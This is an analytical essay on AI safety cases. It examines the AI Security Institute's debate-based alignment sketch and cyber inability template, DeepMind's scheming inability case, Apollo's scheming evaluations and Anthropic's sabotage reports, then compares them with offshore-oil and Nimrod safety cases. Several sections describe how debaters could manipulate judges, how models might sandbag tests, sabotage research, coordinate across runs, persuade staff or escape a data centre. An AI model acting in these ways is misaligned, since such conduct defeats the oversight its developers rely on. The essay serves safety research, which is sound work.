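Even the exhaustive debate could give false answers, because some truths are hard to argue for step by step. An experienced researcher may be right that a project will fail without being able to prove it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives this problem more weight, arguing that an AI system's advantage over people probably comes less from computation than from facts it has learned and they haven't. Debaters can also defend some falsehoods step by step, for example by changing a word's meaning from one subclaim to the next. A judge who sees only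 the last subclaim would miss the change, and prover-estimator debate doesn't penalise it.

The judges are a larger problem. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random mistakes to average out over many debates, but training would teach the debaters to exploit any consistent bias. They propose trial debates to measure how biased judges are, and admit that good results in mathematics might not carry over to questions without checkable answers. They also don't know how small the bias must be.

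Trials published since then give mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, with about half starting from a false general belief. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, so judges were still often wrong. Talking to a single AI adviser that argued for one side brought no improvement. Recursive debate should make judging easier because the judge decides only one small subclaim, but this experiment did not test that.

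In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) looked for errors that don't average out. They wrote AI debates about detective stories and gave one side a rhetorical advantage, such as technical jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. Among 369 judges, this shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because the experiment used only debates in which the rhetoric had already swayed at least one AI judge. The tricks might also cancel out if both debaters learned them, but the experiment always gave them to only one side.

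Training needs far more judgements than people can provide, so the sketch uses a model that simulates human judges. The developer has to show that the simulation is accurate and that the judge model isn't secretly helping the debaters. For the second point, Buhl and colleagues suggest an inability argument, based on tests showing that the judge model can't deceive in this way. So the alignment argument depends partly on this older kind of argument, applied to a weaker model.

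AI judges have weaknesses of their own. In the tests by Carro and colleagues, debate made GPT-5.2 a more accurate judge but did not significantly improve most of the other models. Kenton and colleagues found that debate protected the judge from manipulation better than training without a critic, where the solver learned to insert fake comments from the judge. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but prevented the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues still think that debaters will learn to manipulate the judge unless developers restrict them.

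### Claim 3: the agent stays honest in use

An agent that was honest in training might later become less honest, so the sketch relies on continued training during deployment. The debaters argue about every answer and action, and the developer retrains them every *k* steps with the same reward as before. As evidence, the developer would show that the updates are frequent enough and reach every copy of the model.

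This support is a plan for a system that nobody had built, and it depends on the first two claims remaining true. If a debater learns to hold back after an update, or a new kind of question confuses the judges, further training could make the agent worse. One forum commenter worried that judges would face questions unlike any they had seen before. A reply suggested keeping the questions similar to those in training and retraining the simulated judges too. This is possible but limits the research the agent can do.

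Buhl and colleagues also leave open what counts as a single "action". It could be a line of code, an experiment or a whole paper. The choice affects how much training costs and what an error rate means, since one error in 1,000 lines of code is very different from one in 1,000 papers.

### Claim 4: the setting can tolerate the remaining errors

The sketch applies only to low-stakes settings, in which a small number of bad decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Buhl and colleagues take this definition from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, along with a limit on the total damage. If the training reward is perfect, the company's total loss compared with using a fully aligned system is at most O(ρ*k*√*T*), where:

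- ρ is the most that any single decision can cost
- *k* is the number of decisions the agent makes before retraining can correct it
- *T* is the total number of decisions
- O means that the limit holds up to a constant factor
- √*T* means that the loss grows more slowly than the number of decisions

For example, suppose a bad decision causes a loss of at most one unit, retraining happens every ten decisions, and the constant is 1. Over 10,000 decisions, the total loss is at most 10 × 100 = 1,000 units. Over a million decisions, it is at most 10,000 units, so the maximum average loss per decision falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The setting is low-stakes if ρ*k*, here ten units, is small compared with everything the company has at stake.

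The reward will not be perfect because judges make mistakes. In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues give the fuller limit O(ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*). The added term covers errors that the reward fails to catch. Continued training can't remove these errors because it rewards them, and the term grows in direct proportion to the number of decisions. With an error rate of 0.001, it adds 1,000 units over a million decisions. At 100 million decisions the two terms are equal, and after that the added term is larger.

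To show that these errors would not be disastrous, Buhl and colleagues divide the danger into sabotaged papers, malicious code hidden in the agent's output, and the agent's escape from the data centre. They develop only the argument about sabotage. Its first step is that successful sabotage would take at least *Z* bad actions, because the developer checks each paper in several separate debates and uses it only if it passes them all. An analysis of how an agent might attempt sabotage would support this step. The second step is that an agent with error rate ε won't take that many bad actions before the next reset. They call this step straightforward to support with a calculation.

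Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, has an error rate of 0.001, and needs ten bad actions to sabotage a paper. It makes one error per run on average. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in ten million. At two runs a day, the company could expect one such run in roughly 12,000 years.

But the error rate alone doesn't show that errors are independent. An agent could behave perfectly in nine runs out of ten and make ten errors in the tenth. It would still average one error per run and would succeed at sabotage about once every five days. Without independence, the calculation guarantees only that the chance of sabotage is at most the expected number of errors divided by the number needed, or one in ten here. To lower that bound to one in ten million, the developer would need an error rate of one in a billion.

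Buhl and colleagues can't assume that errors are independent, because they worry that a scheming agent might misbehave only where the judges can't detect it, so that its remaining errors add up to a plan. They therefore assume that every error has the worst possible effect. They would need to be just as pessimistic about the timing of errors, and an average error rate doesn't limit how many occur in one run. A strict limit on each run, such as at most one error in 1,000 actions, would solve the problem, but the prover-estimator proof limits only the average. The later method by Li and colleagues gives a guarantee for each question, which is closer to what the calculation needs, but it still assumes that the judges are right.

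Repeated checks on the paper have the same weakness. If each of five checks misses a flaw one time in ten, and the checks are independent, all five miss it once in 100,000 times. If they tend to miss the same flaws, all five could miss it one time in ten. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that the errors of AI judges using the same model were strongly correlated, and that mixing models from different families did not make their errors independent.

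Resetting the data centre should stop the agent from building a plan over several runs, as long as the agent can't interfere with the reset. Buhl and colleagues add that separate runs might coordinate without communicating, because the same model may make the same choice each time. Honest answers could also do harm. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* counts only wrong answers as errors, but *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that correct statements in a debate can reveal information the developer wants to keep secret.

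In the forum discussion, one author agreed that claim 4 was the weakest part of the sketch and said the sketch gave too little attention to the possibility that staff would depart from the set-up, for instance because the agent persuaded them to change it. The team had treated the low-stakes setting as a stopgap because it hoped to extend the argument to high-stakes settings, where a single action could be disastrous and retraining would come too late. One idea is to have the agent propose and debate many actions before it carries any out. Buhl and colleagues expect this might be enough to repair claim 3 but would only partly repair claim 4.

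## Which premises the documents develop, and whether authorship explains it

In their three documents, the institute and its co-authors discuss some premises at length, assume others, and leave some for other people to argue. If their public mission explains these choices, we would expect companies and independent researchers to have chosen differently when they wrote similar arguments. The table sorts the main premises. "Argued in detail" means only that the authors broke a premise into parts or named the evidence that would support it, though in many cases nobody has that evidence yet.

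| Document | Argued in detail | Assumed | Placed outside the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber inability template | The exercises resemble real attacks; the pass marks match human skill; the testers brought out the model's full ability | Conventional and novel attacks cover everything; only the exercises and pass marks need checking; lack of effort and sandbagging are the only reasons a score might mislead | How much risk is acceptable; the benefits of AI; dangers other than cyberattacks; safety culture |
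| Control sketch | The tests brought out the agent's full ability to leak information; the safeguards work as well in use as in testing; the developer predicts risk cautiously | The agent may be working against the developer | Harms other than leaks |
| Debate-based alignment sketch | Training settles on good play; good play is mostly honest; the agent stays honest in use; a few errors cannot do serious harm | The data centre is secure; the model is only slightly better than people; the model holding back is the main way training could fail | What counts as an unacceptable outcome; the copy of the model that advises staff |

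The institute wanted arguments that developers could reuse, critics could review and researchers could turn into projects. An author who wants reuse will prefer general premises, because the next user would have to remove any details about one company. An author who expects review will prefer premises that someone can check, and one with a research agenda will leave gaps visible. But private authors can want all these things too, so a premise that suits the institute's aims is only weak evidence that those aims explain it.

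### Whether the tests are good enough

Seven of the template's 11 numbered items of evidence support claims about testing. All three main premises of the control sketch are about how far a developer can trust its test results.

The debate sketch is the exception. Buhl and colleagues describe it as the first safety case sketch whose central evidence is theory about training rather than test results. It uses tests only in supporting roles, such as trial debates to measure how biased the judges are.

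The type of argument explains the documents' emphasis on testing better than the institute's authorship does. A developer who claims that a model can't hack has little evidence except the model's failures on tests, so anyone who writes this argument has to explain why those failures support the claim. The institute also had its own reason to develop premises about testing, because it tests models and a reviewer can check a claim about a test by reading the transcripts or running the test again. But when the institute moved to an argument about training, the emphasis on tests largely disappeared, even though its mission stayed the same.

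### How much risk is acceptable

Goemans and colleagues explicitly leave the limit on risk for others to set. Buhl and colleagues argue that their agent can't cause "unacceptable outcomes" but don't define them, and they give a formula for the company's maximum loss but no figure for how much loss would be too much. The safety case on misuse that institute staff helped write in May 2025 does use a numerical limit, but the developer has to supply the number.

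The template may leave out a figure because the institute has no regulatory powers, and a figure written by officials might have looked like government policy. Leaving it out also lets developers use the same template in countries with different limits.

However, the template's outside authors already had their own reasons for leaving out the number. One of them, Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, had co-written the paper on risk thresholds that Goemans and colleagues cited to justify their choice. The outside authors would probably have left the number out even if no official had worked on the template.

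### The company behind the model

The AI Security Institute expected a full safety case to include evidence about a company's organisation. The template includes little of this evidence, and the debate sketch includes less. Both include some where a technical claim depends on how the company behaves. The template includes audits and two defeaters about commercial pressure. In the debate sketch, Buhl and colleagues want evidence that the company will follow its own plan for using the agent, and suggest that it commit to regular checks by outsiders.

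A government body that relies on companies for access to their models has a motive to avoid this subject, because a company might be less willing to share a model with an institute that criticised its culture. The body also can't inspect a company's management. There is no direct evidence that the motive affected the documents, and the defeaters about commercial pressure are evidence that it didn't. A simpler explanation is that the templates are meant to be reused, so they can't describe a particular company's staff.

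The authors may also have carried the omission over from earlier work on safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by researchers at the University of York, lists 13 documents from the institute, AI companies and independent groups. It criticises this literature as a whole for concentrating on whether a finished model is safe to release and containing little about the company's earlier decisions. Its examples include both the cyber template and the 2024 framework by Clymer and others, which had no government authors.

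The York researchers also read the institute's February 2025 paper as implying that arguments about organisational culture matter only for less capable systems. If they are right, the institute left culture out partly because it expected other evidence to matter more for advanced models. That would be a technical judgement that a private author could also have made.

### Whether the lists are complete

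Goemans and colleagues propose support for five of the template's eight side-claims and leave the other three as unsupported assumptions. Each of those three states that a list is complete, but some of the supported side-claims are also about completeness, such as those on the choice of risk models and test set-ups.

Buhl and colleagues assume less. To support their list of ways the judging could go wrong, they would use evidence that enough red teaming was done. To support their list of ways the agent could do harm, they would use advice from experts. But they have no evidence for their belief that exploration hacking is the main danger during training. Across the two documents, four claims of this kind have no support, and five have at least a proposal for how to support them.

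The institute's authorship doesn't explain much about whether a document leaves its list of dangers open or argues that the list is complete, because the institute's purposes give it reasons to do either. Making a document reusable is a reason to leave the list open, since an author can't know what dangers a future model will pose, but preparing for review is a reason to defend the list, since a missing item is one of the first things a critic will look for. The difficulty of the problem is a better explanation, because a private author would find it no easier to show that a list is complete.

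### Gaps in plain view

The template contains eight defeaters and ends with five questions for further research. The debate sketch has two empty evidence boxes, five areas of open problems and an admission that the argument is not yet strong.

Of the five patterns, this one best fits the institute's mission. The institute has no model to release, so it loses little by admitting a gap in its argument, and it can fund work on a gap that is well defined. A company that admits the same gap gives critics a reason to oppose a release.

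The idea of using sketches to find gaps also appeared outside the institute. In October 2024, Marie Buhl and colleagues, in their general paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, called for researchers to sketch safety arguments and identify what they still had to discover before anyone could write a convincing one. Buhl then co-wrote the template and led the debate sketch. Irving had proposed something similar in August, so either could have influenced the other. Besides, any argument about a system that doesn't exist yet will have gaps, whoever writes it.

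### A company's inability case

The inability case that Google DeepMind published in May 2025 is the closest match to the cyber template. It uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as its main example and concerns the danger of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* sets out the argument that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that tests show the model lacks at least one of these. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case. Stephen Barrett, their lead editor, had also been first author of the 2025 study that assigned probabilities to the template.

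DeepMind developed its tests most fully and released them for others to use. The reviewers found the results moderately good evidence that the model could not reliably do the test tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the same abilities in real use.

DeepMind also left others to set the level of risk. It claimed that the model could not cause "severe harm" but did not define the term. In an earlier paper, the company had written that deciding whether a harm is severe is "the purview of society", not of Google DeepMind. Goemans and colleagues made a similar decision, but DeepMind was writing about its own product. The reviewers had to choose a definition before they could continue, and they settled on a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

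The case also lacks information about the company. It concerns a model that staff use internally, but the reviewers could not tell which staff used it, for what work or under what supervision. They did not know whether "internal" meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They found no evidence about the company's safety processes either. The institute could not easily have obtained such information about a company, but DeepMind already had it.

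DeepMind considered the harm a model might do by sabotaging code, research or decisions, but gave no argument that these were the only ways it could do harm. The reviewers objected more strongly to DeepMind's premise that ordinary supervision stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm. DeepMind inferred from this premise that a model under similar supervision would need comparable skill to cause such harm.

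The reviewers replied by citing two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Neither accident required anyone to hide anything. Knight Capital's loss was too small to meet the reviewers' own definition of severe, but the CrowdStrike failure met it, costing an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone.

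The reviewers were also unsure whether DeepMind had written an inability argument. If the model is safe partly because people are watching it, the case is closer to a control argument. Goemans and colleagues had a similar problem because they relied on monitoring and emergency shutdown to deal with novel attacks.

The two documents differ more clearly in how they handle doubt. Like Goemans and colleagues, DeepMind listed defeaters. But it expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors over about four months, and did not explain why the remaining doubts were acceptable. The reviewers also found that its diagram was missing side-claims. In the template, Goemans and colleagues labelled their three bare assumptions, so a critic can find them at once.

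This could mean that a company defending its own model is less inclined to point out what it hasn't shown. But Goemans and colleagues were demonstrating how to write a safety case, so they had a particular reason to draw every part of it. DeepMind's researchers were also presenting a new set of tests, and the reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the case to make a decision or had only published it as research.

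### An independent paper on scheming

Another set of inability arguments comes from Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, which appeared in the same month as the cyber template. Apollo Research led the work, although one of the 16 authors, Tomek Korbak, was at the institute and had also co-written the template. They divide the risk into three factors:

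P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will, if it can) × P(an unacceptable outcome follows, if it does)

If the three probabilities were, say, 50%, 10% and 2%, the risk would be 0.1%. An argument that the model can't scheme lowers the first probability, and an alignment argument lowers the second. An argument that the model couldn't do serious harm anyway, or that safeguards would stop it, lowers the third.

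The formula doesn't establish whether one in 1,000 is low enough, and Balesni and colleagues don't set a limit either. They do describe unacceptable outcomes more concretely than Goemans and colleagues do, giving an example for each of seven scenarios. In one example, a model with very dangerous hacking abilities gets a "medium risk" rating because it deliberately did badly in its tests.

They also do more work on completeness. They list four assumptions behind any inability argument that relies on tests:

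- the developer has identified every ability that could lead to harm
- its tests cover all these abilities, or failure on the existing tests reliably predicts failure on the missing ones
- the tests are realistic enough to predict behaviour in use
- the testers brought out the model's full ability

The first two assumptions are about completeness. For each assumption, Balesni and colleagues explain why it is hard to satisfy and suggest what might help, such as involving a wider range of experts or studying how ability at one task carries over to another. They accept that there is no agreed procedure for showing that a list of threats is complete. An independent group thus gave a long discussion of a kind of premise that the institute partly took for granted in its template. Korbak worked on both papers, so the presence of someone from the institute can't explain the difference.

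Subject matter partly explains which premises the documents develop. Goemans and colleagues discuss sandbagging briefly because they think it matters less when the danger comes from human attackers. Sandbagging is central to a case about scheming, and Balesni and colleagues work through three possible replies to it: that the model is incapable of sandbagging, that monitoring would reveal it, or that the testers have prevented it.

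The last reply usually relies on training the model with examples of good performance. Suppose a model can solve a physics problem by derivation or by simulation, and is much better at simulation. If the testers' examples contain only derivations, the training may steer the model away from its better method and hide the ability they are looking for. Goemans and colleagues discussed the same weakness in one sentence and a footnote.

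The template by Goemans and colleagues goes further than Balesni and colleagues do in questioning the company's motives, because it includes commercial pressure in its argument. Balesni and colleagues say a full case would probably need protections for whistleblowers, but they limit themselves to arguments from tests. In a footnote, they note that a developer with an incentive to make its model look less dangerous might train it to do badly, and they put this outside the scope of their paper. If working with a government institute had made authors reluctant to question companies' motives, the template should have said less about them than Balesni and colleagues did.

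### Two arguments from incentives

Roger Grosse of Anthropic published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* in 2024. ASL-4 is one of Anthropic's safety levels, for models that could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by acting on their own. One sketch relies on studying a model's internal workings, another on control, and the third on the incentives that training creates. The sketches are hypothetical examples and do not represent company policy.

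The incentives sketch is the nearest private counterpart to the debate sketch. Buhl and colleagues classify their own argument as an "asymptotic guarantee", which they note Google DeepMind calls "incentives". Both sketches base their predictions of a model's behaviour on what its training rewarded, but they depend on different premises. Buhl and colleagues have to show that training rewarded honesty, so they mainly need accurate judges and evidence that training has converged. Grosse has to show that training did not reinforce a deceptive character in the model, which depends mainly on what the training tasks could have encouraged. One commenter objected that there are many kinds of deceptive character to rule out, which would weaken the evidence against all of them.

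The company and the institute are about equally open about gaps in their arguments. Grosse concedes that none of the three sketches fully deals with the risk of sabotage. For one claim, about whether a model could manipulate its own internal activity, he notes that a real safety case would need a justification, and that it isn't clear what this would look like. This serves the same purpose as an empty evidence box, and Anthropic published it about six months before the debate sketch. A company will evidently disclose such gaps, at least when the argument is about a hypothetical system and no release depends on it.

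### Reports on real models

Anthropic later assessed Claude Opus 4, a model it had already released. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic described the report as practice for obligations it might face under its own safety policy. In the full report, Anthropic (2025) explained that Claude Opus 4 had not reached the level of ability at which the policy would rely on such an assessment.

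In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) says that Anthropic's misalignment safety case took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. The 60-page report covers nine representative paths to catastrophic harm. The usual plan of using capability, alignment and control as three separate supports did not work for the model. Without monitoring, current models could already "do a lot of quite scary things", so Anthropic could not base its conclusion on a lack of capability.

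Someone who sketches a safety case can choose a system that suits the argument, such as the isolated agent in the debate sketch. Bowman's team had to assess a model as the company was using it, and Bowman found that this revealed constraints that hypothetical exercises had not.

The form of the argument also changed. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* observes that people who sketch safety cases often aim for strict logic, while the evidence about a real model is fuzzy and someone has to weigh it. Anthropic graded the strength of its evidence, and for the path that seemed hardest to rule out, it had only "moderate" evidence that the model was not inclined to cause harm and "weak" monitoring. The commentator welcomed the grades but doubted that such an imprecise method could ever give much confidence that a model was safe.

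Anthropic published two reviews with the report, one by an internal team and one by METR, the independent evaluator. METR (2025) also examined the passages Anthropic had removed from the public version and found the removals justified on balance. Anthropic wrote another sabotage report, for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR reviewed it in March 2026.

These reports suggest that authors' access to a company affects which premises they develop more than their mission does. Anthropic could question its own staff about how they used the model, while the institute would have needed the company's permission. But authors with access don't always use it, as DeepMind's case shows. Lack of access also doesn't fully excuse the gap in the template, because Goemans and colleagues could have listed what a developer should reveal about its organisation without having that information themselves.

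### Motives and published evidence

The best reason to expect authorship to matter is that companies have products to release. The reviewers of DeepMind's case warn that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken an argument that a developer writes about its own system. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes a broader worry that writing a safety case encourages researchers to look for reasons why a model is safe. That could affect officials too, although they don't have a model of their own to defend.

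The company documents give this idea mixed support. A critic of companies would predict DeepMind's missing side-claims, but not Anthropic's decision to publish an outside review of its report. Neither example is very informative, because companies choose what to publish. A company that wrote a one-sided case might not publish it, and outsiders would then see only the more careful work.

### The same people and the same arguments

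The documents are also less independent than the names of the organisations suggest. Many of the same people wrote them.

| Person | Institute documents | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Buhl | Cyber template, debate sketch | General paper on safety cases, October 2024 |
| Jonas Schuett | Cyber template | General paper on safety cases; paper on risk thresholds |
| Tomek Korbak | Cyber template, control sketch | Apollo-led paper on scheming |
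| Buck Shlegeris | Control sketch | Apollo-led paper on scheming |
| Joshua Clymer | Control sketch, misuse case | 2024 framework of argument types; Apollo-led paper on scheming |
| David Lindner | None | Apollo-led paper on scheming; DeepMind's inability case |

Goemans and colleagues thank others for reading drafts or offering ideas, including Mary Phuong, who later became first author of DeepMind's inability case, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo. They also thank Robin Bloomfield, a safety case specialist who later helped review the DeepMind case. Their paper cites Anthropic's three sketches.

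The types of argument also have a common origin. Clymer's framework set out what an inability argument requires eight months before the template appeared. Buhl and colleagues present their sketch as the next in the same sequence, following the template and the control sketch. Authors who start from the same plan tend to develop the same premises, even if they work for different employers.

Irving's part in inventing debate may have shaped the debate sketch more than the institute's mission did. With a different chief scientist, the institute might have written about another method and shown different gaps. That would be an effect of who wrote the sketch, but not of the institute being a public body.

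Three documents are also too few to establish a pattern. Any three texts will share some features by chance, and here even the shared features have exceptions. The institute's three purposes make the problem worse, because together they could justify almost any choice of premise.

Government appears most clearly in the premises of the cyber template, which directs developers to public authorities for help at three points. Buhl and colleagues give government no comparable role in the debate sketch, although all four worked at the institute. If public authorship explained the template's references to government, the debate sketch should contain at least as many. The template's subject, cybersecurity, explains them better, because governments hold much of the relevant information.

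DeepMind, a private author, also left others to decide what risk is acceptable and neglected the company, so these omissions are not unique to public authors. But the comparison can't rule out an effect of public authorship, because the institute may have influenced the private drafts. DeepMind had cited Irving's plan a month before it published its inability case, so the two organisations could share an omission because one learned from the other.

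A fair test would need a team of officials and a team at a company to independently write the same type of argument about the same model. Nobody has published such a pair. Earlier drafts would also help. If a draft showed that an official had asked Goemans and colleagues to remove a section on company culture, that would be better evidence of an authorship effect than any comparison of the finished texts.

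## Who writes safety cases in established industries, and what safety engineers object to

In established industries, the company that runs a hazardous system normally writes its safety case. This company is the duty holder, meaning it is legally responsible for the hazard, and a public body judges the case. The institute's documents differ because a public body helped write the arguments and no company is required to use them.

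### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in November 1990 that the operator or owner of every offshore installation write a safety case and submit it to a regulator for acceptance. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations.

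*Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992) describes how the government began by giving responsibility for offshore safety to a single regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), where Barrell ran the new offshore division. The division grew from about 100 staff in April 1991 to 226 a year later, including 108 inspectors, and planned to reach about 400 by 1994.

Some chemical plants on land already sent safety reports to HSE, but these only had to supply information. An offshore operator had to demonstrate that it had identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks, and reduced them to the lowest reasonably practicable level. Barrell thought it would be inconsistent for a regulator to demand such a demonstration without deciding whether to accept it.

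In law, "reasonably practicable" means that an operator may leave out a precaution only if the cost and trouble of taking it would be far out of proportion to the risk. The operator has to prove this, so it must consider what else it could do as well as how large the risk is. A developer using the cyber template has to show only that the risk is acceptable, and could complete it without considering a cheap measure that would reduce the risk further.

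The present rules are in the UK Government's *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. For oil and gas, HSE shares the regulator's role with a government minister. The rules for a fixed production platform cover its whole life:

| Stage | What the operator does | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Sends a description of the planned installation | Comments, but does not accept or reject it |
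| Before operation | Sends a safety case at least six months ahead | Accepts the case before the platform may operate |
| Operation | Reviews the case at least every five years and revises it after any material change | Decides whether to accept material changes; can order revisions and stop operations |
| Dismantling | Sends a revised case at least three months ahead | Accepts the revisions before work may begin |

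### Why the operator writes it

Barrell argues that a regulator shouldn't write the safety cases itself, even if it has hundreds of specialists and perhaps could. Preparing a case takes a great deal of managers' time, and this is one of its main benefits, because they come to understand the risks of their own installation. The operator needs that understanding more than the regulator does, because only the operator can run the systems that keep a platform safe. A company that submitted a perfect argument written by someone else might satisfy the regulator but learn very little.

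Cullen heard similar evidence when he later led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) quotes a railway inspector who told the inquiry that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective". Senior executives who gave evidence had been surprised by how much their employees could contribute.

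An operator can be legally responsible for a safety case without doing the thinking behind it. Baily (1996), in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, reports that onshore project teams generally managed the first offshore safety cases and relied heavily on consultants, who left once HSE had accepted the document. Offshore workers often found it hard to relate the finished safety cases to their daily jobs. Baily was an HSE inspector and otherwise thought the regime a success, which makes these criticisms more credible.

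HSE accepted 225 cases for existing installations by the deadline of November 1995 and refused none, but Baily says it accepted many only after the operator had committed to major improvements. An official evaluation, using a sample of operators' own figures, estimated that the regime had cut the average risk to an individual worker by about 70%. The industry was also carrying out Cullen's other recommendations, at a total cost of £2.3 billion to £2.6 billion, about 80% of which went on hardware. Better equipment probably made a large difference, although some operators may have bought it because of what they found while writing their cases.

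Later evidence is mostly opinion. Burger (2019), in *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)*, asked whether a safety case was the most effective way to control major hazards offshore. Among those who answered, 20 of 21 people from the industry, 12 of 14 workers' safety representatives and 13 of 14 HSE inspectors agreed. One dissenter thought the whole management system controlled the hazards, "not just one safety case that few people read". Participants also complained that the documents kept getting longer and less usable.

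In their general paper on AI safety cases, Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that there was little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, though practitioners mostly think they do. The offshore record is reasonable evidence that legal duties, inspectors, new equipment and written arguments work in combination. It is much weaker evidence that written arguments work alone, and they are the only part the institute can supply.

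### Criteria, forms and model arguments

HSE helps operators but doesn't write their arguments for them. Its *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, issued in 2006, sets out 36 principles that HSE staff use to judge a case. The fourth, for example, is that the operator should search systematically for all reasonably foreseeable major accident hazards. HSE explains what an adequate search involves, but leaves the operator to carry it out and defend the result.

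Other official bodies supply more of the content. The NHS publishes a blank report form for the clinical safety cases that suppliers of health software must write. In its guidance on infusion pumps, which deliver drugs at a controlled rate, the US Food and Drug Administration asks manufacturers for a safety argument and gives examples of hazards to cover. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, has written preliminary safety cases that national air traffic services can adapt to their own airspace. The cyber template is most like Eurocontrol's documents, because it supplies reasoning as well as headings.

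Supplying reasoning in a template creates a risk that companies will copy it. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases written only for compliance tended to follow a "repetitive, mechanical format", and that secretaries at consulting firms had prepared some of them. This doesn't prove that templates cause copying, because these cases had other faults that could explain their poor quality. But anyone who copied the cyber template would also copy its three unsupported assumptions, and a reviewer used to seeing them might stop questioning them.

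*Clear, Compelling Arguments* raises a related concern about a proposal by Clymer and colleagues to turn successful safety arguments into fixed standards. Safety cases come from a style of regulation that sets goals and lets each company work out how to meet them. If officials turned a model argument into a rule, companies would lose that freedom and might have to follow an argument that doesn't suit their system.

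The best defence of the institute's approach is that frontier AI had no established practice to summarise in 2024. HSE, by contrast, describes its principles as "distilled experience", and by 2006 its staff had been assessing offshore cases for more than a decade. Publishing a worked example early gives people something specific to criticise. General principles could follow once companies had written enough cases to learn from, and the early templates should then be replaced.

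### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failure of a British safety case involved the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. The plane exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, traced the danger to poor design and modifications from the 1960s onwards.

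The Nimrod had a safety case, finished about 18 months before the fire. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) calls it "a lamentable job from start to finish". According to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

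Haddon-Cave gives two different accounts of who wrote the Nimrod safety case. His 2009 review names the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. In his 2017 speech, he says the ministry outsourced the case entirely to the manufacturers. He also says that the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in it, and that very few of them knew it existed. The case left 40% of the risks without proper mitigation, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, and officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session "on a warm afternoon".

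Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety", meaning that documents had taken the place of safety. He listed a dozen faults in military safety cases, including excessive length, obscure language and audits that examined the process but not the argument. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, lists the Nimrod faults in an appendix to its guide for inspectors.

Haddon-Cave commends an article by Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, who thought that complicated diagrams dazzle both their makers and their readers. Kelly's examples include Claims, Arguments, Evidence, the notation the institute chose. The number of boxes in a diagram doesn't show how good the argument is. The institute's diagrams are less open to this criticism than most, because they mark some of the places where support is missing. If a company filled in every box, its diagram would lose this protection unless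 a reviewer examined what the company had put in them.

Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable. He recommended shorter documents called "risk cases", which the regulator or the armed forces would write instead of industry. He also wanted front-line crews and maintenance staff to have a major role. The armed forces operate the aircraft, which makes them closer to an oil company than to the AI Security Institute, so having them write risk cases would not be a clear precedent for public drafting. Having the regulator write them is harder to reconcile with offshore practice, because the regulator would then be judging its own work. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them.

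### The critique from York

Kelly and his colleague John McDermid told the Nimrod Review that engineers should write a safety case while developing a system, and that reconstructing one years later does more harm than good. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, three other York researchers, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan, make a similar objection to AI safety cases. They point out that writers on AI justify safety cases by their record in other industries, but that this record doesn't support those writers unless they adopt the methods behind it.

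The missing method that the York researchers discuss most is considering a system's whole life. The argument that an aircraft is safe to fly rests on careful engineering decisions throughout its development as well as on test flights. The researchers think AI safety cases rely too heavily on tests of the finished system. They would also include earlier decisions, such as whether to remove information about dangerous weapons from the training data, or whether to build a type of model whose reasoning is harder to follow.

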